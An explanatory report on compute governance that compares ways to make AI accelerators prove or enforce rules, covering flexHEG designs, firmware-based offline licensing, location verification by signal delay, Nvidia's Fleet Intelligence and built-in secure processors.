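# Four ways to make AI chips that can prove or enforce rules: firmware, built-in secure processors, bolt-on monitors and server-level controls

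## What a guaranteeable chip is and where the rule-checking can sit

A guaranteeable chip is an AI chip with added hardware or firmware that lets its owner prove how they have used it, or that blocks uses that break an agreed rule. Such a rule might cap the computation used to train a single model, or require a current licence for very large jobs. The idea is part of compute governance, the area of AI policy that works through the hardware AI runs on.

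AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the arithmetic of AI models. The best known are Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Governments are interested in them because a leading model needs thousands of them and only a few companies can make them. Within one country, a regulator might not need special chips, because it could have cloud companies report on their customers. But rival states may have no intermediary that both would allow into their AI programmes. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes that a device next to the chip could fill this role, because it could check the work locally and pass on only the result.

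Ordinary accelerators have few features that could help prove or enforce rules. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that even Nvidia's H100, a high-end data-centre GPU, has no sealed record of its own use, and that whoever controls the host computer can reset or forge the counters on the chip. Someone therefore has to add a rule-checking mechanism, and much of the debate is about where to put it.

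### From chip to rack

Nvidia's NVL72 is a useful machine to have in mind. It packs 72 Blackwell GPUs into one or two liquid-cooled racks. Petrie and Aarne describe its layout, drawing on the industry analysts SemiAnalysis.

The smallest piece is the GPU, which spends most of its time multiplying matrices. It keeps the model's weights and intermediate results in high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor. Two GPUs and one general-purpose processor, the Grace CPU, form a unit called a GB200, which also has two network interface cards (NICs) that connect it to the wider data-centre network. Two of these units share a tray, which is in effect one server. Eighteen of these trays hold the rack's 72 GPUs. Separate trays hold the NVLink switches, which give every GPU in the rack a fast connection to every other.

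Data reaches a GPU by several routes at very different speeds. For the older H100, Petrie and Aarne give about 3 terabytes per second between the chip and its own memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink to nearby GPUs, and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the standard connection inside a server, towards the wider network. In the NVL72, traffic to other racks leaves through the NICs, while stored data and saved copies of the model's weights travel over a second network that also connects to the internet. A checking device closer to the chip can monitor more of this traffic, but it must handle far more data per second.

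Instructions come from the host processor. A developer typically describes a model in a framework such as PyTorch, which splits the work among the GPUs as small programs called kernels. Nvidia's proprietary drivers convert the kernels into machine instructions.

Power reaches the chip by its own path, from the building's supply to the rack, then the tray, then through voltage regulators on the board. A Blackwell GPU can draw up to about 1,200 watts, so its activity has a large effect on power draw.

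The GPU, the NICs and the management controller each run their own firmware, the low-level code that controls how a device works. The management controller is a small computer that monitors and controls the server over its own network, independently of the main processors. In the NVL72 it sits on a plug-in module whose design is close to the DC-SCM industry standard, so an operator can replace it without replacing the motherboard.

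The operator whose conduct is in question controls the building that houses all of this equipment. Scale also makes checking harder. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, enough to fill more than 220 racks of this size. Any one of those chips, watched alone, would seem to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so a checker has to work out what many chips are doing together. The same run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and Meta traced most of the unexpected ones to hardware faults, so any protection against tampering by the owner must still allow repairs.

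### Proving and preventing

Verification proves what a chip has done, while enforcement stops it from doing what the rule forbids. Suppose a treaty caps training at a certain number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to measure computation. With verification alone, a laboratory could still train past the cap, but it could not then produce a certificate showing that it had stayed below it. With enforcement, the run would stop at the cap. The difference matters most for promises about the future, since a certificate covers only what has already happened.

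Proving that something did *not* happen takes more work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) suggests a method called compute accounting. The owner collects a signed receipt for every job its data centres have run, shows that none of the jobs fed a forbidden training run, and then shows that together they add up to the centres' full capacity. A hidden run would show up as capacity not covered by the receipts. The method only works for chips the verifier knows about, so it would miss a secret data centre.

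Both verification and enforcement depend on attestation, a cryptographically signed statement by hardware about its identity and the code it has loaded. The device holds a private key that its owner is not supposed to be able to extract. When it loads code, it computes a short fingerprint of the code and signs it with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Trusted execution environments (TEEs) are protected areas of a processor whose code and data the machine's operator cannot read or change undetected. They use attestation to show outsiders that the protection is in place. Commercial accelerators already have a version of this, called confidential computing. Nvidia's *Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* dates it to the Hopper generation, which includes the H100.

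That is a head start, but it has limits. Monfared and colleagues stress that attestation shows which code a machine loaded, not how the owner then used the machine. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) notes that attestation also depends on trusting the manufacturer and its handling of keys. This account, by the research organisation FAR.AI, covers a May meeting where over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems. It adds that protection against sophisticated physical attacks is typically limited.

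### Two kinds of violator

How much protection is enough depends on the attacker. A covert violator cheats only if it expects not to be caught, while an overt violator breaks the rules openly.

Petrie and Aarne assume that a company violating domestic law would do so covertly. It would fear whistleblowers, so it would confine the scheme to a few trusted employees, and perhaps to a few devices that it could report as lost. The number of employees could be larger, since Volkswagen's emissions fraud involved dozens. A state that secretly cheats on a treaty could assign hundreds of specialists to the job, and it might have planted a weakness earlier, while helping to design the mechanism. A state that openly leaves the treaty no longer needs secrecy, so it could have thousands of experts work on unlocking its entire stock of chips.

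A lasting trace of tampering may be enough against covert violators, provided that someone inspects the hardware for it. A trace is useless if the violators are overt, so the hardware has to stop working before they get control of it.

Sources disagree about whether any mechanism can hold out against an overt violator with the resources of a state. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), the memo that launched the idea, required that there be no technically viable way around the check, even by sophisticated physical tampering, that leaves the device usable. Longview Philanthropy, in a call for grant proposals titled *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, expects overt violators to succeed and regards covert ones as the "sweet spot" for technical measures. The evidence so far favours Longview's view. Petrie and Aarne themselves think that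 nation-states can probably break the best enclosures now available, and they settle for a lower standard, under which most actors should lose more than they gain by cheating.

### The 2024 proposal

The term "guaranteeable chip" comes from that August 2024 memo and from a longer interim report the same month, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, by Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple. Ammann and Dalrymple were both at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public research funder, and Dalrymple had developed the original concept. Its name, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, was soon shortened to flexHEG. "Flexible" means that the parties can update the rules after the chips have shipped.

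In the design the interim report prefers, each accelerator and its memory sit inside a sealed enclosure with a small chip called the secure processor, which the 2025 reports rename the guarantee processor. Data and instructions must pass through this chip to enter or leave, and it can read, encrypt or block them. A trusted component placed on the data path in this way is called an interlock. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, a tamper response erases the secret keys and permanently disables the accelerator, for example by blowing many microscopic fuses. Changes to the rules need signatures from an agreed number of authorised parties.

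These parts could work together to verify or enforce a cap on training computation, for example. Each secure processor counts the operations that went into an intermediate result, attaches the count as a signed receipt, and sends both to the next accelerator. There, another secure processor checks the signature and adds its own count. The receipts trace back to the random numbers from which training began, and their total is the computation spent on the model. To show compliance, the owner releases a statement that the total is below the cap, without revealing the total itself. To enforce the cap, the secure processors block accelerators from combining partial results whose total would exceed it.

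Adding up the chips' receipts can count the same work more than once. Say one chip spends 10 units of computation on a result that two other chips both use, and each of those adds 5 units. Their receipts show 15 each, which sum to 30, although the three chips did only 20 units of work. The secure processors therefore have to track where each contribution came from. The 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues also lists as unsolved the problem of outside computation smuggled in disguised as training data. Petrie and colleagues expect a solution, but they had not worked one out.

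The interim report estimates that encrypting the traffic between accelerators would also use roughly 3% of an H100's computing power. Encryption takes about 60 operations per byte, so encrypting NVLink's 900 gigabytes per second would need 5.4 × 10¹³ operations per second. An H100 can perform 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple integer operations per second.

Dalrymple's first vision was stricter than any of this. The chips would enforce an agreed set of rules by themselves and report nothing to anyone, and no authority would need to know where they were. Some of the rules would also limit what future rules could demand. By April 2025 the four authors had concluded that key parts of that vision were probably out of reach, at least for early versions. A chip cannot detect malicious intent, because a search for security holes looks the same whether the searcher wants to repair or exploit them. People also could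 not reasonably trust brand-new hardware without inspecting it occasionally, and inspectors need a register of who owns the chips and where they are. The authors therefore widened the definition of flexHEG to include devices that only verify. This matters for the less ambitious designs, because several of them can verify much better than they can enforce.

### Four other places to put the checking

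The interim report named four alternatives to its own design.

| Alternative | Where the checking happens | Enclosure suggested in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Changed firmware | On processors that existing accelerators already contain | Optional, added in an extra assembly step |
| Built-in secure processor | Inside the accelerator chip, as a separate block or hidden among its circuits | Possibly one the size of the chip |
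| Bolt-on monitor | On a device attached to a finished accelerator, measuring power and other coarse quantities | None specified |
| Server-level controls | In network switches or controller processors that govern a group of GPUs | One the size of a server |

Petrie and colleagues preferred to put a separate secure processor beside every accelerator. They considered it the simplest way to make sure that each accelerator follows the rules, although they allowed that more efficient arrangements might exist. Outsiders can also audit a separate chip more easily than one inside a closed-source accelerator. Accelerator designers can work largely as before, and the same secure processor can serve several of their products. The tamper-responsive enclosure suits situations where inspection or ordinary enforcement is impossible. A device that monitors communications, memory and usage meters can also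 support finer rules than one that monitors only power.

These reasons are not equally strong. The one about enclosures has little bearing on where the checker should sit, because the authors' list allows a tamper-responsive enclosure around an accelerator with changed firmware. The point about finer rules is a good argument against the power monitor but not against a built-in processor, which could observe at least as much. Auditing is the strongest argument for a separate chip, especially for a country that cannot inspect Nvidia's design process or its suppliers' factories.

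Making the secure processor a separate component also creates a weakness, which the paper concedes. Someone can divert accelerators before the assembler fits the secure processor, or remove it before the chip reaches its user, and so obtain accelerators with no restrictions. A footnote proposes pairing the two cryptographically, so that each accelerator runs only with its own secure processor. But the maker would have to change the accelerator to allow this, and avoiding such changes was part of the case for a separate chip. The interim report left the method of pairing as an open research question.

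In a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) made the preference for a separate chip sound less like a principle, explaining that the original design included one because the team planned to demonstrate the idea on an existing Nvidia processor. A future accelerator could carry the secure processor on the same silicon. Two months later, Petrie and Aarne called a modified or replaced NIC a promising way to put an interlock on existing accelerators. The 2024 design is best read as a reference point, since its authors are still considering alternatives.

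### What builders have made so far

The memo's goal was "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025, given a concerted research effort. It rated the necessary components between 2 and 6 on the nine-step technology readiness scale and set a target of 7 or above for all of them by the end of that effort. The interim report mentioned a proof of concept already under way, using off-the-shelf parts and costing under $5,000 a unit. Its builders did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

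Progress since then has been piecemeal. By April 2025, a flexHEG prototype was taking high-resolution power measurements. Longview Philanthropy describes a first prototype for verifying a chip's location, but it still depends on the host processor being trustworthy. *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* used power readings and utilisation data to estimate the computation in training runs on a single hobbyist-sized board. In June 2025, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* still called flexHEGs "conceptual".

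*AViD Workshop 2026* judged many of the verification approaches under discussion not yet ready to deploy at scale. It reported that two companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, and the research institute RAND were recruiting engineers in May 2026 to build prototypes of verification systems. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, which cites the 2025 reports, Ammann and Dalrymple ask for about $30 million over three years to reach readiness level 5 or 6. That is lower than the level hoped for in the memo by the end of 2025.

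### Six yardsticks

The interim report set 18 objectives for a complete system, and its 2025 successor set 25. Six questions cover most of what matters when comparing designs.

Mechanisms differ in what they can observe. A power meter can show that a chip is busy, while an interlock can read the data going into it. The source of a reading matters as much as its detail, because a precise counter is of little use if the operator can rewrite it.

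Mechanisms differ in what they can stop. Some can only produce evidence. Others slow or stop the chip unless it has an operating licence, which is a signed permission limited by time or usage. An interlock could in principle block one forbidden job while letting other work continue.

A chip's resistance to tampering is better judged by the effort needed to unlock the thousandth chip than the first. An attack that takes a laboratory and a week of skilled labour per chip is hard to repeat on ten thousand chips, whereas a software flaw shared by every chip can be used to unlock them all at once.

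Outsiders must be able to audit the chip well enough to satisfy both its owner, who worries about a hidden channel for spying or sabotage, and the verifier, who worries about a hidden way around the rules.

A finished design only helps once it covers a large share of the chips that matter, and chips already in data centres stay useful for years. Petrie and Aarne are targeting 2027 for large-scale deployment because data centres built between 2025 and 2030 may still house the important AI work done afterwards.

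Petrie and Aarne roughly guess that operators would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical circumstances, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% with high-level political backing. The 2024 design might use 3% of computing power to encrypt NVLink traffic. By that estimate, this alone is more than most operators would accept by choice, and the enclosure would add to the cost.

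## Changing the firmware of existing chips

Changing a chip's firmware requires less new equipment than any other way of making the chip able to prove or enforce rules. The manufacturer writes the new code, owners install it like any other update, and processors already inside the accelerator do the checking.

### The small processors inside a GPU

Besides thousands of arithmetic units, a GPU contains small general-purpose processors that manage the rest of the chip. Nvidia said in 2024 that its chips typically have between 10 and 40 of them. One handles security and start-up. Another adjusts clock speeds and voltages as the chip heats up. A third, which Nvidia calls the GPU System Processor, sets up the GPU and manages its resources, work that the driver on the host computer used to do. Some of these processors' firmware is stored in a memory chip on the circuit board, and the driver loads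 the rest from the host's disk each time the machine starts.

A rule in firmware could observe and control only what these processors can reach. They can count clock cycles, read temperature and power sensors, and slow the chip down or stop it. They can observe little of the computation, because the matrices pass through the arithmetic units at terabytes per second, too fast for a small controller to keep up with. So firmware can measure how long a chip has been running much more easily than it can determine what the chip is training.

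### Secure boot and rollback protection

A rule in firmware is worthless if the owner can simply install different firmware. Phones and servers commonly have two protections against this. Secure boot makes sure that a device runs only code signed by its maker, and it works as a chain:

1. At the factory, the maker builds a small piece of start-up code into the chip and burns in a fingerprint of its own public key. Nobody can change either of them afterwards.
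2. When the power comes on, this code runs first. It loads the next piece of firmware and checks the maker's signature on it.
3. If the signature is valid, the chip runs that firmware, which checks the next piece in the same way, and so on until the whole chip is running.
4. If any check fails, the chip does not start.

This leaves a gap, because old firmware also has a valid signature. If version 7 is the first to contain a licence check, an owner could avoid the check by reinstalling version 6. Rollback protection prevents this by storing a minimum version number that can only increase. Once the minimum is 7, the chip rejects version 6. Makers often keep the number in microscopic fuses, which the chip can blow but never restore.

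However, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) points out that the owner has to raise the minimum after installing the update, and that the regulator should then ask for proof, ideally through attestation. The minimum also doesn't protect against flaws in the versions it still allows. If version 7 turns out to have a security hole, the maker can release version 8 and tell owners to raise the minimum again, but an owner who wants to use the hole can stay on version 7 indefinitely.

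There is little public documentation on whether existing accelerators have these protections. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 NVL, a version of the H100 sold as a plug-in card, describes a separate security controller that checks the GPU's firmware before letting the GPU start, and it lists rollback protection among the controller's functions. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has every feature the licensing design strictly needs, though the amount of spare secure memory is unknown. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the H100's rollback protection is probably not secure enough, in which case the scheme would need new chips. They may disagree partly because they consider different opponents, since Petrie was writing about smugglers and the later report is about treaties between states.

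### Offline licensing

Petrie, who later co-wrote the flexHEG reports, used these protections to design a scheme called offline licensing. The idea came from two reports from earlier the same year, one of them by RAND. Under the scheme, an accelerator stops working unless its owner keeps supplying it with operating licences from a regulator. It is "offline" because the chip needs no live connection to anyone. In the simplest version, the owner could email the regulator a list of chips and load the licences sent in reply.

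Each chip has a unique device ID that is very difficult to alter. The owner sends the IDs to the regulator, perhaps with details of who is using the chips, where and for what. If the regulator approves, it creates a small file for each chip containing the device ID, a licence number and the number of clock cycles the chip may run, and signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is part of the chip's firmware, so an owner who tried to substitute another key would invalidate the maker's signature on the firmware and the chip would not start.

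When the chip starts, it looks for a licence in its memory and runs four checks. The licence's device ID must match the chip's. The licence number must be higher than any the chip has used. The allowance must make sense (it cannot be negative, for example). The regulator's signature must be valid. The chip then records the licence as used, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally while the meter counts down. At zero it halts and looks for another licence. If there is none, it displays an error message and does no more computing until the owner provides one.

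Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles. A chip running at 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly an H100's speed, would use them up in just under seven days.

Petrie chose clock cycles because they are the closest thing to running time, and every AI chip can count them. Chips also tend to have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. But the count shows only how long a chip has run, so it can't be used to tell a forbidden training run from ordinary chatbot traffic. The licence can only switch a chip on or off, which is all Petrie wanted from a first version. A stolen chip would work until it used up the cycles its licence allowed. A regulator that found chips missing during an inspection could stop issuing licences for them, and in an emergency it could delay new licences for everyone.

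RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) describes a gentler variant in which an unlicensed chip runs at 1% of its normal performance. Ten thousand unlicensed chips would then do at most the work of a hundred licensed ones, far too few to train a leading model. Each chip could still run diagnostics and accept a new licence.

The hardest part of the design is making the chip remember which licences it has used. Ordinary flash memory is not good enough, because the owner can usually write to it. Petrie suggests using spare fuses of the kind that store the minimum firmware version, but a chip may have only tens or hundreds of them left. If a chip has 100 spare fuses, uses one per licence and stays in service for five years, each licence must last 18 days on average. With 30 spare fuses, each must last two months. Longer licences use fewer fuses, but they also let a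 chip run for longer after the regulator has decided to cut it off.

Power cuts make this worse. In the basic design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its licence. Large training runs are often interrupted, as Meta's Llama 3 run was. Not every interruption involves turning off a server, but each one that did would use up a licence and a fuse for every chip in that server.

Petrie's alternative needs no secure memory. At each start, the chip generates a request containing random data and accepts only a signed reply to that request. This prevents the owner from reusing an old reply, but every restart has to wait for the regulator, so the licensing is no longer really offline.

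Petrie lists other weak points, including tampering with the meter, avoiding the usage check, disabling the halt and stockpiling licences. The chip could partly counter meter tampering by comparing several meters and cancelling the remaining allowance if they disagree. The regulator could partly counter stockpiling by demanding attested proof that old licences are spent before issuing new ones. How well the other weak points could be protected depends on details of the chips that are not public.

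In April 2024, Petrie roughly estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six months, with deployment possible within a year. A better-protected hardware version could follow in two to four years and use the same licence files. Well over a year later, Nvidia, the company best placed to build such a scheme, has instead focused on software that reports where its chips are but cannot switch them off.

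### Locating a chip by signal delay

Export controls restrict where chips end up, so an enforcer may care more about a chip's location than its workload. GPS is a poor way to check location. Data centres block satellite signals, and researchers have forged GPS signals with equipment costing about $200, according to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. The report recommends measuring signal delay instead.

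A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. The signature shows which chip answered. The time sets a limit on how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the answer arrives after 1 millisecond, the signal spent at most half a millisecond travelling each way. Light covers 300,000 km per second in a vacuum, so the chip is within 150 km of the server. In optical fibre, light covers about 200,000 km per second, which reduces the limit to 100 km.

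The chip's answer usually takes longer than the distance requires, which makes the circle around the server larger than it needs to be. One reason is that internet traffic rarely takes the shortest route. IAPS gives the example of a packet from Moscow to New York that travelled 11,050 km to cover a distance of about 7,500 km. The chip also needs time to compute its signature, and each millisecond this takes adds 150 km to the circle's radius.

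Whether that matters depends on how far the server is from China. Hainan, in the far south of China, is about 2,000 km from Singapore. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 km away, so it cannot be there. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so even a 1-millisecond answer to a server there would not rule out China unless the regulator assumed that the signal went through fibre.

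No cheat can beat a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum, but it is so generous that many honest chips would fail to prove where they are. IAPS guesses, from moderate experimentation with real delays, that this could happen more than half the time. A limit based on fibre would clear more honest chips, but an operator with an unusually fast link could appear closer than it was.

Delay can also show only that a chip is near a server, not that it is far away, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains. An operator can always slow an answer down, but can never make it arrive faster than physics allows. A regulator cannot use delay to prove that a chip is in China. It can only require owners to prove that their chips are somewhere else, and investigate those that fail. The paper's results also show that precision depends heavily on having servers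 nearby. The method placed a B200, a Blackwell GPU, within 79 km, but an older V100, whose nearest reliable server was farther away, only within 298 km.

More ambitious methods estimate a position by combining delays from many servers, but they are easier to fool. IAPS cites a 2010 experiment in which added delays moved a computer's apparent position by up to 1,000 km, with a 74% chance of escaping detection. An attacker might also take control of a landmark server. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026) raises the more basic concern that someone with physical access might extract the chip's private key, after which a signed answer would no longer prove which chip sent it. The paper proposes identifying each GPU by its physical quirks instead.

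Cost is unlikely to be an obstacle. IAPS estimated in 2024 that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates under $1 million for the firmware, plus $2.5–12.5 million a year for the servers. Even that yearly server cost is about the price of one to four NVL72 racks, which press reports usually put at roughly $3 million each.

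Avellar and Grunewald also explain why a signed answer is useful. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme used non-working replica servers with the right labels and serial-number stickers to fool inspectors. A replica could not have signed a landmark server's message. But the method works only after a chip is installed and connected to a network, so it can't detect smugglers diverting chips in transit or from a warehouse.

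### What Nvidia's software does

In December 2025, Nvidia announced a monitoring service, now called Fleet Intelligence, that it described as optional. The software would estimate a chip's location partly from how long it took to communicate with Nvidia's servers, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story carried by the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Engineers had demonstrated a rudimentary delay check on H100s before the announcement.

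The service became generally available in 2026 and is free. According to Nvidia, the owner installs a small program on each server, which collects readings such as temperature, power draw, errors and utilisation and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service, where the owner can view them on a dashboard. Once a day, or on request, the program also collects signed measurements of firmware and configuration from each GPU, and Nvidia compares them with the expected values. This check, called attestation, works only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin chips, so H100 owners get only the monitoring.

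Fleet Intelligence cannot change anything on the server. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that Nvidia left out any way to disable GPUs to avoid concerns about kill switches.

The program runs on the host computer, which the operator controls, and uses attestation features that the chips already had, so strictly speaking it does not change the firmware. An operator who doesn't want to be located can stop running it. Nvidia would notice that the reports had stopped, but the GPUs would keep working. With an operating licence, by contrast, a chip stops working if its owner stops cooperating. A regulator could combine the two by renewing licences only for chips that have recently proved where they are.

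The software is still optional for most customers. Jacobs thought the original version was unlikely to do much against smuggling, since operators could decline it. Nvidia has since started to use access to its chips as leverage. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, citing Bloomberg, reported in November 2026 that cloud providers in that region must enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to its chips. Outside that programme, enrolment was still voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from everyone who used the software.

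On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that the tool was then monitoring more than 100,000 GPUs. That is a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia gave no start date, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no published penalty for refusing. Voltgrid News also cited an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the location is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China.

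The bigger problem is that the requirement only affects companies that deal openly with Nvidia and want to keep buying. A shell company that buys chips through a reseller and ships them on has no such relationship to protect. Nvidia says it will continue to check on chips in person after delivery, and a bill in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would require some form of location verification for exported AI chips.

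### Two precedents

Chip companies have locked features before, for commercial reasons. Two cases are similar enough to offline licensing to be informative, but they support different conclusions.

Intel launched On Demand with its fourth-generation Xeon server processors in January 2023. Some of these processors contain circuits that the buyer has not yet paid for, such as accelerators for compression, encryption and database searches. To unlock one, the customer buys a licence, and Intel issues a signed file for that particular processor. The customer's software passes the file to the processor, which checks it and stores it in protected memory. The feature becomes available after a restart. The system can also produce signed meter readings, so Intel can charge by use.

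This is very close to what Petrie proposes, and it shows that signed, chip-specific licences can work in a commercial product. But it is weak evidence that they can resist attack, because a customer who never buys a licence still has a useful processor and so has little reason to break the lock. An unlicensed H100 would be useless under Petrie's scheme, so a smuggler would have a strong reason to break the lock. Intel also designed its circuits for licensing from the start, whereas Petrie hopes to add licensing to chips that have already left the factory.

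In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up gaming cards, so Nvidia designed the new RTX 3060 to detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed. Miners had a reason to remove the limit, but Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and its firmware would prevent anyone from doing so.

The card went on sale on 25 February 2021, and the limiter held for less than three weeks. In mid-March, Nvidia published a test version of its driver that contained internal development code and, on some systems, removed the limit. The company withdrew it, but copies were already circulating.

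Nvidia tried again in May 2021 with a revised limiter on several models, and this one lasted longer. By August, mining software had brought the cards back to about 70% of full speed. In May 2022, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

Petrie argues that licensing is probably easier than limiting mining, because a licensed chip does not have to recognise what kind of work it is doing. That is a fair point about the second failure, in which mining software got around a limiter that had to pick out one kind of calculation from all the others. It does not address the first, in which Nvidia released genuine code with a mistake in it and everyone who kept a copy could go on using it. Rollback protection is supposed to prevent this, but only on chips whose owners install the correction.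 The rewards for getting around licensing would also be far greater, since an RTX 3060 had a list price of $329, while data-centre GPUs sell for tens of thousands of dollars each.

### Limits of the firmware route

Secure boot stops an owner from removing a rule, but it also means that only the manufacturer can add one. A government that wants licensing on Nvidia's chips therefore needs Nvidia to write and sign the code. Petrie suggests that Nvidia might agree if this allowed it to sell to customers whom export controls would otherwise exclude. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) recommended a similar bargain, in which chips with approved security and governance features would be exempt from new export restrictions.

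The rule is then only as secure as the manufacturer's signing key. Anyone who stole the key, or who had help from an employee with access, could sign firmware that omitted the rule, and every chip would accept it. In February 2022, a group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's network and demanded, among other things, that the company remove the mining limiter. The group leaked two of Nvidia's code-signing certificates, which other criminals used to make malware look genuine. Those certificates were for Windows software, not for the firmware that starts a GPU, but the theft shows that such keys attract attackers and that a large chip company can lose them. The regulator's licence-signing key would be just as sensitive. Petrie suggests splitting the power to sign licences among several regulators, so that each licence would need signatures from, say, two-thirds of them.

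The problem with existing chips is persuading their owners to install the update. New chips can leave the factory with the licensing firmware loaded and the minimum version set, but the owner of an existing H100 gains nothing from an update that lets a regulator turn the chip off. Petrie proposes requiring the update by law where possible, and elsewhere making it a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Owners could prove through attestation that they had installed it. These measures would probably work on large cloud companies, which need warranties and new chips, but not on someone who already has smuggled chips and never expects to deal with Nvidia again. The update is therefore likely to reach the most cooperative owners first and may never reach the others, a serious weakness in a scheme whose main attraction is that it could cover existing chips.

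Outsiders would also find it hard to check the code. Nvidia has published the source code of its Fleet Intelligence program, and in 2022 it made part of its Linux driver open source, but the firmware on the GPU remains proprietary. Neither a regulator nor a foreign buyer could rule out a back door in it. Even without a back door, a faulty update could halt every chip that installed it. Petrie recommends that auditors review the design and researchers try to break it, with both groups independent of the manufacturer. They could do little without the source code, which only the manufacturer can provide.

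Finally, the signature check itself can fail. Flaws in the permanent start-up code are especially damaging because no update can repair them. In 2018, researchers disclosed such a flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console, and neither company could fix the consoles already sold. Attackers can also use fault injection, which means physically disturbing a chip so that it makes an error at a critical moment. In *One Glitch to Rule Them All* (2021), Buhren, Jacob and colleagues used voltage faults to run their own code on the security processor inside three generations of AMD's server chips.

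Petrie accepts that a firmware-only scheme would be vulnerable to physical attacks, but hopes that they would need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. The equipment behind the AMD result was cheap, which weakens the first hope. The second is more plausible, at least for smugglers, because fault injection requires someone to work on each machine. A government could afford that labour. Exploiting a flaw in the start-up code, or in any signed firmware that the chips still accept, would take far less labour.

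## Building a secure processor into the chip

A rule in firmware runs on processors that the manufacturer designed for other jobs, and an attacker can bypass it by getting past one signature check. A manufacturer could instead add circuits to the chip that are designed to check rules, and put them where an attacker would have trouble reaching them.

The checker is also hard to leave out, unlike the separate chip in the 2024 proposal. A factory prints an accelerator's circuits onto a piece of silicon, called a die, using patterns called masks. If the masks include the secure processor, every accelerator made with them has one, even those that smugglers steal on the way to the assembler. Petrie and Aarne add that attackers would find it much harder to modify signals that never leave the die.

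The price is a long wait. Only the accelerator's designer can make the change, and it does nothing about chips already in use.

### What accelerators already contain

Designers could build on components that Nvidia's chips already have. The H100 has a controller that checks its firmware at start-up. Nvidia's GPUs also contain the GPU System Processor, which has access to everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers, according to a description that Petrie and Aarne quote. The security logic on Nvidia's controllers appears to be formally verified, meaning mathematically proved to meet its specification. The H100 also has dedicated circuits for encrypting PCIe traffic. Drawing on RAND's work, Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the H100 has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses and traffic over NVLink and PCIe.

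These parts were not designed to withstand attacks by the chip's owner. Nvidia built the counters for debugging, and firmware can access them, so Ansari considers them the weakest basis for a rule if the operator is hostile. Ordinary chip security assumes that the owner wants the protection to work, but here the owner may be trying to defeat it and has physical access to the chip.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) sketches a design in which every data-centre AI chip has a hardened security module. The module blocks the chip unless its firmware is valid and up to date and, where a regulator requires an operating licence, that licence is current. CNAS thought that chip companies could add most of what is missing with moderate effort, by extending features they already have. It expected the main difficulty to be protecting against physical tampering.

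### Four places to put it

| Placement | What it could read | What it could stop | What an attacker must do to remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block on the main die | Instructions, counters and memory traffic, if the designer connects them | Anything wired through it, up to the whole chip | Alter or disturb circuits inside the accelerator |
| A separate chiplet in the same package | Data entering and leaving the accelerator, if it sits on that path | That traffic | Open the package and bridge the fine connections between dies |
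| Logic inside the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Model weights and other data held in memory | Reading from and writing to that memory | Replace the memory stacks |
| Thousands of small blocks across the main die | Very little about the workload | The small function each block controls, and so the whole chip | Defeat most of the blocks without breaking the circuits around them |

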